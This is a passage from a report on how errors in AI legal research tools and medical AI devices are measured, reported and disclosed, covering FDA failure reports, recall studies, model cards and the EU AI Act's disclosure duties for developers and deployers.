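Both companies have since replaced or upgraded the products in the study. The largest independent comparison since then is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI got 69%. The lawyers lost some of their marks for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, but the comparison still shows that lawyers working without AI make mistakes too.

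Vals AI's legal research report includes no results for LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the products most large firms use may be better or worse than the ones it tested.

A firm cannot tell from Vals AI's total scores how often a tool relied on outdated or nonbinding law. Evaluators gave each answer up to three points for its sources. A relevant citation could still earn two points if it came from a court that does not bind the one in question, or if the law had since been amended or superseded. Vals AI also told the products which jurisdiction to search, which removed one possible source of error. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores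 were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's did not drop.

Other results from 2025 vary with the tool. LLRX describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks. Work done with Vincent AI, a tool with a legal database, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. Work done with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no such database, contained more. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model sat a law school exam and applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to government agencies on unclear statutes. The model treated the doctrine as current law because the Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A search of an up-to-date database could have prevented the error.

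A second AI system may not catch the rulings that legal research tools misattribute. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well 14 configurations of language models check citations. It concludes that looking cases up in a database has largely solved the problem of fake citations. The models caught nearly all the easy mismatches between a real case and the claim it was supposed to support, but the share they caught fell by 16 to 63 percentage points on hard ones. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, missed 40% of the cases in which the cited page of an opinion did not support the claim, even with its reasoning effort set to high. The models often went no further than recognising that a case was on the right topic.

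Making the models stricter increased false alarms. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a test on legal briefs with planted errors. The most sensitive system found 83% of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

The order of the checks also matters. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, instructs the model to find the case, fetch the opinion, search it for the quoted words and then read it to verify the holding. The search would have passed Westlaw's answer about *Bragg*, because the words about players' intellectual property are in the opinion. Only reading the opinion could reveal that those words describe the defendant's announcement.

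### What the profession requires and what firms have done

US lawyers are responsible for their research, whatever tool they use. Most states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which require competence (Rule 1.1) and supervision of non-lawyers' work (Rule 5.3). Bar associations in California, Florida and New York issued guidance on AI in 2023 and 2024, and New York's task force wrote that lawyers must understand the benefits and risks of the tools they use. Magesh and colleagues point out that no legal AI company had published the information lawyers would need to understand those benefits and risks.

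The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that how much checking a lawyer should do depends on the tool and the task. It suggests, for example, that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract the tool later summarises. This gives firms a good reason to test their tools, but they would need separate results for each kind of question to know which answers a lawyer should keep checking.

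Courts have dealt mainly with invented cases. By early 2026, lawyers or people representing themselves had submitted AI hallucinations to a court in nearly 1,000 documented incidents, according to LLRX. In April 2026, a federal appeals court addressed a subtler problem in *United States v. Farris*. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts that a lawyer had filed a brief prepared with CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw, and had left "staff" to check it. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The judges wrote that using real authorities "does not absolve him" and that lawyers must verify both the citations and the propositions they submit.

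There is little evidence that law firms test whether their research tools confuse rulings with arguments. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond Chatbots* claims that 85% of the 100 top-earning US firms have adopted CoCounsel Legal, so many of them could run such tests. Paul Weiss, a large New York firm, evaluated a rival product called Harvey, but it used no quantitative benchmarks and published no results, according to Magesh and colleagues. Paul Weiss and five other firms also supplied questions and model answers for the Vals AI comparison, but its published scores do not separate misattributed rulings from other inaccuracies. Firms may well have more detailed results that they keep private, but those would not help a small practice that cannot afford its own tests.

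### Whether "check every citation" is enough

The usual advice to check citations prevents this kind of error only if "check" means reading the cited passage closely enough to see who is speaking and what the court decided. Many lawyers, particularly after years of headlines about nonexistent cases, could reasonably take it to mean confirming that a case is real and has no warning flag, which would not have caught the *Bragg* error.

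Thomson Reuters argues that lawyers can usually spot inaccurate answers quickly by using the references and KeyCite. That is plausible when the tool cites an overruled case directly, but less so when it cites a valid case that discusses an overruled one. When asked which standard applies to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI cited a case that was still good law and had a positive symbol from Shepard's, but the answer came from that case's description of an older decision that the Supreme Court had since overruled.

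Careful reading also takes time, and saving time is the main reason to buy the tool. Magesh and colleagues write that lawyers must either verify every proposition by hand and lose much of the benefit, or skip some of the work and risk breaching their duties. A more specific warning would help a little. A lawyer who knew that a product sometimes attributes a party's argument to the court could go straight to the cited paragraph and look for "contends" or "argues".

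Magesh and colleagues found numerous Westlaw answers that relied on an overruled or reversed case without citing it, so a lawyer who opened every link in such an answer would not have seen that case. They suspect that the software wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed only the citation.

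## Failure reports on medical AI devices

The Michigan results on Epic's sepsis model reached other hospitals through journals and the press. For medical devices, US law provides a more direct route. A clinician notices a failure, the hospital or the manufacturer reports it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA publishes the report in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. The manufacturer then corrects the device or warns its customers, and other hospitals learn of the fault.

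A hospital's reporting duties depend on what happened to the patient. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out hospitals' duties, and its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* sets out manufacturers' duties.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Death related to a device | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury related to a device | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
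| Hospital | Malfunction without serious harm | Voluntary | None |
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |

Suppose an AI tool misses a collapsed lung, but the radiologist sees it and treats the patient. The patient is unharmed, so the hospital does not have to report the miss to anyone. The manufacturer has to report it only if it learns of the miss and considers it a malfunction that could seriously injure another patient.

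A manufacturer can choose to recall a device, or the FDA can order a recall. Hospitals do not necessarily have to stop using a recalled device, as RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains. For software, the remedy may be an update or a warning notice.

### What the reports contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 FDA-cleared AI devices and 943 reports on such devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports (63%): a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which gives readings through an app. According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure seems inconsistent with the paper's table, in which the four product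 types with the most reports account for only 82%, but under either figure most AI devices have few reports or none.

Many reports do not necessarily mean that a product is bad. MAUDE does not record how often hospitals use each device, and Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Products with few reports can still have serious failures. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

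Most of the reports on the microbe system are about cases where it mistook one microorganism for another. Many of these errors seem to come from gaps in the library of known profiles it compares samples with. Laboratories may have noticed the errors because they can identify a microbe by a second method. But Babic and colleagues could not tell from the records how dangerous the mix-ups were, or whether the AI caused them.

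The official categories (malfunction, injury and death) are little help in identifying the cause of a problem. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, but neither caller indicated that the monitor was involved. One report filed as an injury concerned a patient who got a false negative on a heart test from the company HeartFlow, which traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Many of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as taking a reading with an expired test strip.

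The reports leave out much of the context an investigator would need. None of the 943 recorded where the event happened. Location matters more for a model's errors than for a cracked part, because a model's error rate can depend on the hospital's patients. The date of the event was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

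A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on products from the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The share is probably low partly because the list includes imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, and a report on one of these may have nothing to do with AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 399 such systems among the list's 1,614 entries. Their AI typically reduces noise or helps position the patient, and does not produce a diagnosis.

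People who report a device failure may also be unable to tell whether the AI caused it. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and has received at least 100 since. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports are not enough to determine whether it did, because they do not isolate what the AI did or record how many operations used the system in each period.

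### Why a missed distinction looks like an ordinary error

One report can be enough to expose a broken part in a medical device. The hospital returns the device, the manufacturer finds the crack, and other hospitals check theirs. One report of a missed diagnosis reveals less about an AI model, because there is no physical part to inspect and every detection model misses some cases.

In June 2025, somebody reported to the FDA that Sonio Detect, an AI tool for prenatal ultrasound, "wrongly labels fetal structures" and associates them with the wrong body parts. Other clinics would want to know about this kind of failure, but the report, as Reuters quotes it, does not name the structures, so they could not test for the problem or watch for it. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate any safety issue.

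Even when the details are available, the manufacturer may dispute that anything went wrong. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying the data. Medtronic already warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms, so buyers had been told that such a miss was possible.

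Babic and colleagues show the same difficulty with a model that outputs probabilities. If the model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that isn't necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but a report on any one of those patients could not show this.

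Pooling the reports helps only if somebody sorts them by the right concept. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same tool for detecting collapsed lungs, and each sees 50 patients with the condition a year. The tool misses 5% of the 40 who have a chest drain and half of the 10 who don't, which makes seven misses per hospital. If staff report one miss in ten, the average hospital files less than one report a year, too few to show a pattern. The FDA receives 70 reports, 50 of them on patients without a drain, but it can't see this pattern unless the reports mention drains.

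If the reports do mention drains, the counts still understate the problem. For each group, let $n$ be the number of patients with a collapsed lung, $m$ the share that the tool misses, and $r$ the share of misses that staff report. Then the ratio of reports without a drain to reports with one is

$$\frac{R_{\text{without}}}{R_{\text{with}}} = \frac{n_{\text{without}}}{n_{\text{with}}} \times \frac{m_{\text{without}}}{m_{\text{with}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{with}}} = \frac{10}{40} \times \frac{0.50}{0.05} \times 1 = 2.5$$

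The tool misses a collapsed lung ten times as often in patients without a drain as in patients with one, but patients without a drain generate only 2.5 times as many reports. To recover the factor of ten, the FDA would need to know the number of patients in each group. It would also need to know that staff report the same share of misses in both groups, which is doubtful. When a patient has a drain, the staff already know about the collapsed lung and can see that the tool is wrong. When a patient has no drain, the doctor may have missed the collapsed lung too. If staff reported only one in 40 of the misses in patients without a drain, the FDA would receive about 12 reports on those patients and 20 on patients with a drain, and the tool would appear to do worse on patients with a drain.

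*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) argues that reports like these cannot be used to calculate the rate of harm, because nobody records how many patients were exposed. It also cites an analysis in which 45% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, so two reports on one product may concern different versions of its model.

Some failures never produce a report. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. The doctors would have no reason to report a malfunction. Doctors similarly learned to ignore the sepsis alerts.

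Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates. These would cover significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, performance in different patient groups, and comparisons of how the device treats pairs of similar patients. The updates could reveal a gap before anyone is hurt, but the manufacturer would still have to choose the right groups to compare.

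### Recalls and the testing behind them

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This does not require a prospective test on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. Two studies examined whether devices with less testing are more likely to be recalled: Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

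| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time to recall | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days |
| Recalls and clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported testing | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

The 43% is a share of recalls rather than devices, and is about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. About 3% of AI devices had a recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues counted each recall once for every device it covered, so their total of 182 counts a fault shared by several products several times.

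The link with testing is weaker than it appears from the raw percentages. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it lacked a clinical study (uncertainty range about 2% to 17%) and a 3.7% chance if it had one (about 1% to 13%). These ranges largely overlap. Lee and colleagues also adjusted for other characteristics and found a clearer link, with a range of 1.6 to 4.7 around their estimate of 2.8. Even if the link is real, testing may not prevent recalls, since companies that test their products may also be more careful in other ways.

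Recalls are a poor measure of conceptual blind spots. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12% of products that combine software with hardware but only 2% of standalone software products. Software may fail less often, or its failures may be harder to notice. In Lee and colleagues' study, 109 of the 182 recalls were for "diagnostic or measurement errors", a category that could cover both a faulty sensor and a model that misses one kind of patient.

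The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with this kind of problem. The researchers suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in situations unlike those it was designed for. In the same way, a deployer may encounter a blind spot that the developer's tests did not cover.

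Failure reports do not seem to precede most recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice in 18 European countries. The search matched devices by name and may have missed some reports, but manufacturers must often have learned of the fault some other way. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls. A developer could fix a fault through such an update without other hospitals learning that the fault had existed.

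### Tools outside the FDA's system

Much of the AI that clinicians use is not an FDA-regulated device. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* lists three kinds that often fall outside the FDA's authority: decision-support software that does not legally count as a device, models that hospitals build for themselves, and generative AI assistants. If an assistant that drafts medical notes regularly turns "the patient denies chest pain" into "the patient has chest pain", the doctor can correct the note and complain to the vendor, but the device rules may not require either of them to tell the FDA.

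This gap matters because such tools are now common. In a survey of 124 people, mostly hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, the AI tools respondents encountered most often were "ambient scribes" (37%), which draft notes from conversations with patients. Clinical chatbots and decision support built into health records followed at 31% each.

### ECRI's reporting network

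That survey comes from ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit that has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI. Its main features are:

- **Who may report:** any health care provider, health system or clinician in the United States, free of charge and in confidence.
- **What ECRI collects:** suspected errors, wrong outputs, malfunctions and near misses, whether or not they reached a patient. It accepts reports on AI tools in general as well as AI-enabled devices.
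- **Who sees the findings:** ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators.

The radiologist who caught the missed collapsed lung could therefore report it to ECRI, even though the hospital had no legal duty to report it. ECRI's investigators could also see similar reports from other hospitals and check whether the patients had anything in common. But the network is voluntary and does not count how often hospitals use each tool, so its reports, like MAUDE's, cannot show how often a tool fails. Confidentiality may encourage people to report, but it also prevents outside researchers from searching the reports for patterns that ECRI has missed.

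ECRI's survey also suggests that many errors will go unnoticed. Over the previous year, 31% of respondents had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, even though most respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

By November 2026, the network had begun to receive reports on AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. He named no participating hospitals and gave no timetable. Such measurements could supply the number of patients on whom each tool was right, which both reporting systems lack.

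### Whether hospitals should have to report AI errors

The best argument for legally requiring hospitals to report failures is that they have information nobody else has. A manufacturer usually finds out that its model missed a diagnosis only if a customer mentions it. Even then, it can be hard to find out more. In DarioHealth's reports, one customer refused to help investigate a fault, and another never replied to repeated messages. A legal duty would also make reports from different hospitals easier to compare, since at present a product may have few reports because it works well or because its users are too busy to file them. EU law already requires deployers of high-risk AI to tell the provider about certain risks and serious incidents.

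Experience with existing reporting duties is discouraging, however. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of summary reports, which manufacturers of all kinds of medical device use to report several incidents together. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly claimed to cover a single incident, which hid nearly 12,000 others. A small hospital would probably do worse than these manufacturers, which were legally required to report and had whole departments for doing so.

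Staff may also report less if they fear punishment. ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, warns in 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* that early signs of risk can go unnoticed when clinicians do not feel safe raising concerns. A mandatory report on a wrong AI output would also record the mistake of the doctor who accepted it. Someone also has to read the reports, and about 15 of the 40 scientists in the FDA unit that specialised in AI left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to the Reuters investigation.

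A duty to report every wrong output would therefore produce many more reports like those already in MAUDE. A narrower duty would be more useful. Once someone has identified a group that a tool may handle badly, such as patients without a chest drain, hospitals could report how many of these patients they checked and how many the tool missed. A few hospitals could do this from a sample of their records, without staff having to recognise the pattern in individual cases.

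A warning based on those figures would also need to reach someone with the power to act on it. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who can override it for one patient, who can suspend it across a whole unit, and who can declare it safe to use again.

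## Model cards and the EU's instructions for use

A developer that knows its tool misses untreated collapsed lungs has to record this where a hospital will find it. Many developers use a model card, which is usually voluntary. For high-risk systems in the EU, the law will also require instructions for use. Both documents have a place to describe known gaps, but a developer can describe them too vaguely for readers to act on.

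### Where a known gap goes on a model card

Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* lists the nine sections of their version: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. A developer that knew about the chest drains could name the two groups of patients under "factors", report results for each under "quantitative analyses", and advise hospitals under "caveats and recommendations".

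The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that includes hospitals and AI vendors, adapted the format for organisations that buy or build medical AI. CHAI (2024) published a draft of its Applied Model Card with three fields in which a developer could describe a known gap:

- cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases
- known risks and limitations
- known biases or ethical considerations

The out-of-scope field can prevent mistakes. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after a patient has completed treatment. When researchers applied it to decisions about the first treatment, its recommendations were inadequate.

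CHAI's instructions tell developers to provide "all known risks" and any patient populations for which they discourage use. A developer that followed them would disclose the chest drain gap, but would not have to state in these fields how large the gap is or how it was found. The card also covers test results, including results for subgroups, which in the instructions are mostly demographic, such as race, sex, age and disability. The list is open-ended, but a developer could report results for every subgroup it names without giving a figure for patients who have no drain.

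The draft included one completed card, for an Aidoc tool that flags CT scans with suspected bleeding inside the skull so that a doctor looks at them first. An Aidoc employee was in the group that worked on the template, and CHAI noted that the example was still under review. The card lists known biases as "None", but elsewhere it states that AI tools may underperform for the populations that need them most and that the patients' race was unavailable. "Not tested by race" would have been a more accurate entry.

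The test behind the card used 220 scans. The tool's sensitivity of 96.15% corresponds to catching 100 of 104 bleeds, and its specificity of 94.83% to correctly leaving 110 of 116 other scans unflagged. With only four missed bleeds, the test was unlikely to reveal a type of bleed that the tool misses more often than others. If ten of the 104 patients had a type that the tool misses one time in five, it would still have a $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$ chance of catching all ten. Even if it missed two, nobody could be confident that the type of bleed was the reason. The card reports no statistically significant difference by age, gender or location, but with so few errors to compare, this is weak evidence that the tool works equally well across those groups.

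### How often developers fill in the limitations

Many model cards have no information on limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 17.4% of the cards had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations, according to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

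Newer counts are higher. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

| Study | Cards | What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | About 32,000 | Completed section on bias, risks and limitations | 17.4% |
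| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 | Any section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

Each study counted something different, so these figures do not show that documentation has improved. For example, a card that describes only the intended use would count in the last row. The 18 cards were also unusually long. Their median length was about 1,040 words, compared with 451 and 483 words for the two groups of popular cards they came from, so 67% is probably too high even for popular models.

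A completed section may still contain little information; Aidoc's "None" would count as complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that more than 90% of cards described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but that cards often covered safety and bias superficially. Hugging Face is also a poor guide to what hospitals receive, since many of its models are not medical products. The closest evidence is still the audit of Epic's model briefs, none of which covered even half of the recommended items.

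Language models can now draft model cards, but they need existing documentation to work from. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that removing the research paper describing a model left considerably more sections of its card empty. These tools can save developers time, but they cannot report a limitation that nobody has documented.

### CHAI's public registry

CHAI also runs a public registry where developers can publish completed cards. In March 2025, CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* announced that 36 health systems and AI companies were moving ahead with the cards. Healthcare IT News' *CHAI launches open-source healthcare AI nutrition label model card* quotes the coalition as calling it "a real challenge" to get vendors and customers to agree on a minimum level of transparency.

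The registry could save hospitals a lot of work. CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes a meeting of 15 health systems whose evaluations of a single AI product took between two weeks and two months. They spent much of that time on missing documents and repeated questions to the vendor. The hospitals asked similar questions, including what a product's limitations were, but each phrased them differently.

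CHAI does not certify the products in its registry, so a hospital that finds a card there still has to judge whether the information is complete. The hospitals at the meeting wanted more information than the cards contained, particularly on how vendors monitor their products and respond to incidents. CHAI recommends a new card whenever a developer discovers a new risk or the main performance figures change significantly, and it advises hospitals to ask for an updated card every year.

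### What Article 13 requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Some, including many AI medical devices, qualify because they are, or are part of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. Others qualify because of how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit.

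*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers of high-risk systems to provide instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Four of the required items could cover a conceptual blind spot:

- the accuracy that deployers can expect, with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
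- "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people
- measures for human oversight, including help with interpreting the output

A developer that knew about the chest drain gap would have to disclose it under the first two items, because the tool is less accurate when there is no drain and an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Its duty to give the figures for each group would be weaker, because it could argue that they were not "appropriate".

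The wording is less clear about gaps that the developer has not found. The item on accuracy covers circumstances that are known *and* foreseeable, while the item on risks covers those that are known *or* foreseeable. Read literally, only the item on risks applies to a gap that the developer should have expected but never tested for. A developer could hardly claim that the chest drain problem was unforeseeable, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published it in 2019. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 13, and these could resolve the difference in wording.

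| What a hospital needs to know | CHAI's card | Article 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When accuracy drops | Known risks and limitations | Known and foreseeable circumstances |
| Results for the affected group | Subgroups, mostly demographic | "When appropriate" |
| Margin of error | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| How the developer tested | Type of test, data and validation process | Information on test data, "when appropriate" |
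| What staff should do | Actions at certain steps of the workflow | Human oversight measures |
| Who receives it | Hospitals, and the public if the card is in the registry | Deployers |

### What Article 26 requires deployers to do

*Article 26* requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to monitor it on the basis of those instructions. They must assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them the authority and support they need. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

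The value of these duties depends on how specific the developer's instructions are. If the developer instructs a hospital not to rely on an all-clear when a patient has no chest drain, the hospital must organise its work accordingly. But a hospital told only that performance may vary has nothing specific to follow or monitor.

A deployer may also find a gap that the instructions do not mention. If it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. This would get the warning to people who can act on it, but a hospital that depends on a tool might hesitate to test it if a bad result could force the hospital to stop using it. A precise warning from the developer reduces this problem, because once the instructions tell doctors how to handle patients without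 a drain, a hospital that follows them can arguably keep using the tool for everyone else.

### What makers of general-purpose models must pass on

Many specialised products run on a general-purpose model from another company. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires the model's maker to give the firms that build on it documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation should also help those firms meet their own duties under the Act.

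ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, starting with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date and interaction with other software. A maker could supply these details without naming any distinction that its model misses. The duty to disclose such a gap therefore comes mainly from the general phrase about limitations, and Article 53 also allows makers to protect trade secrets.

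The documentation goes to the firm that builds the product, so it may never reach the hospital. Suppose a model maker knows that its model often confuses "no signs of pneumonia" with "signs of pneumonia". The maker should tell a firm that uses the model to summarise radiology reports. Article 13 would require that firm to tell its hospital customers only if the product counted as high-risk. If a hospital's staff use the maker's own chatbot, Article 53 gives the hospital no right to the documentation.

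### Which duties apply in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force, but Articles 13 and 26 are not. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

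| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Makers of general-purpose models inform firms that build on them (Article 53) | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Instructions for use and deployers' duties for listed uses, such as exam scoring (Articles 13 and 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
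| Developers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Applies since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |

Some hospitals will have to wait longer for these instructions, because a developer that puts a system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 13 until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could buy a collapsed-lung detector in 2029 without the instructions if the first unit went on sale in July 2028. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030.

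The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws already offer equal protection. It may then limit how Article 13 applies to those products, though not Article 26. Medical devices already need instructions for use under the EU's device law, so hospitals still get documents despite the delay. But a hospital that wants the details listed in Article 13 cannot yet rely on the AI Act to get them and should ask for them in its contract.

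The literacy duty is a modest substitute. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and must consider the people on whom they will use the system. Teaching radiologists about patients without a chest drain would be one such measure, but the amended law does not require any particular level of knowledge.

### The same gap as a vague warning and a usable one

A developer could cover the chest drain gap with a standard disclaimer:

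> Performance may vary with patient characteristics. Clinicians should use their own judgement.

This is true of nearly every medical AI tool, so a doctor who reads it has no reason to treat one patient differently from another.

To write a usable entry, suppose a company sells the classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested. Their AUCs of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without do not directly tell a doctor how many patients the tool misses. The developer would need to count the misses at the product's own alarm threshold. A simple model gives a rough idea of the result. Assume that the scores of patients with and without a collapsed lung follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. If the threshold is $t$ standard deviations above the average score of patients without the condition, then

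$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d - t) \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(t)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The two AUCs give $d = 2.20$ with a drain and $d = 1.04$ without. At $t = 0.92$, the tool would catch 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 55% of those without, and would raise a false alarm on 18% of X-rays that show no collapsed lung.

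Suppose the developer then tests the product on 1,000 collapsed lungs and gets the rates below. The counts, version and date are invented, but Oakden-Rayner did find the gap in the way described.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Distinction | The tool misses far more collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain than in patients with one. |
| Size of the gap | Without a drain, it caught 110 of 200 (55%, 95% confidence interval 48% to 62%). With a drain, it caught 720 of 800 (90%, interval 88% to 92%). |
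| Method | A radiologist noticed that many missed cases had no drain, then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set. |
| Patients affected | Anyone with a possible collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet, for example in the emergency department. |
| What to do instead | Do not use an all-clear to rule out a collapsed lung or to move an X-ray down the reading queue. A doctor should read the image as promptly as without the tool. |
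| Version and date | Version 2.1, March 2026. Repeat the test after any update to the model. |

The margin of error matters because the dangerous group is often small. For a detection rate $p$ in $n$ patients, the usual approximation of the 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 patients, the estimate is 55%, plus or minus seven points. With 20 patients, the interval would run from 33% to 77%, so a hospital would know that a gap probably existed but have little idea of its size.

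The advice also follows from the figures. If 2% of X-rays without a drain show a collapsed lung, an all-clear lowers such a patient's chance of having one only to about 1.1%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the cases without a drain would cause a false alarm on about 59% of X-rays with no collapsed lung.

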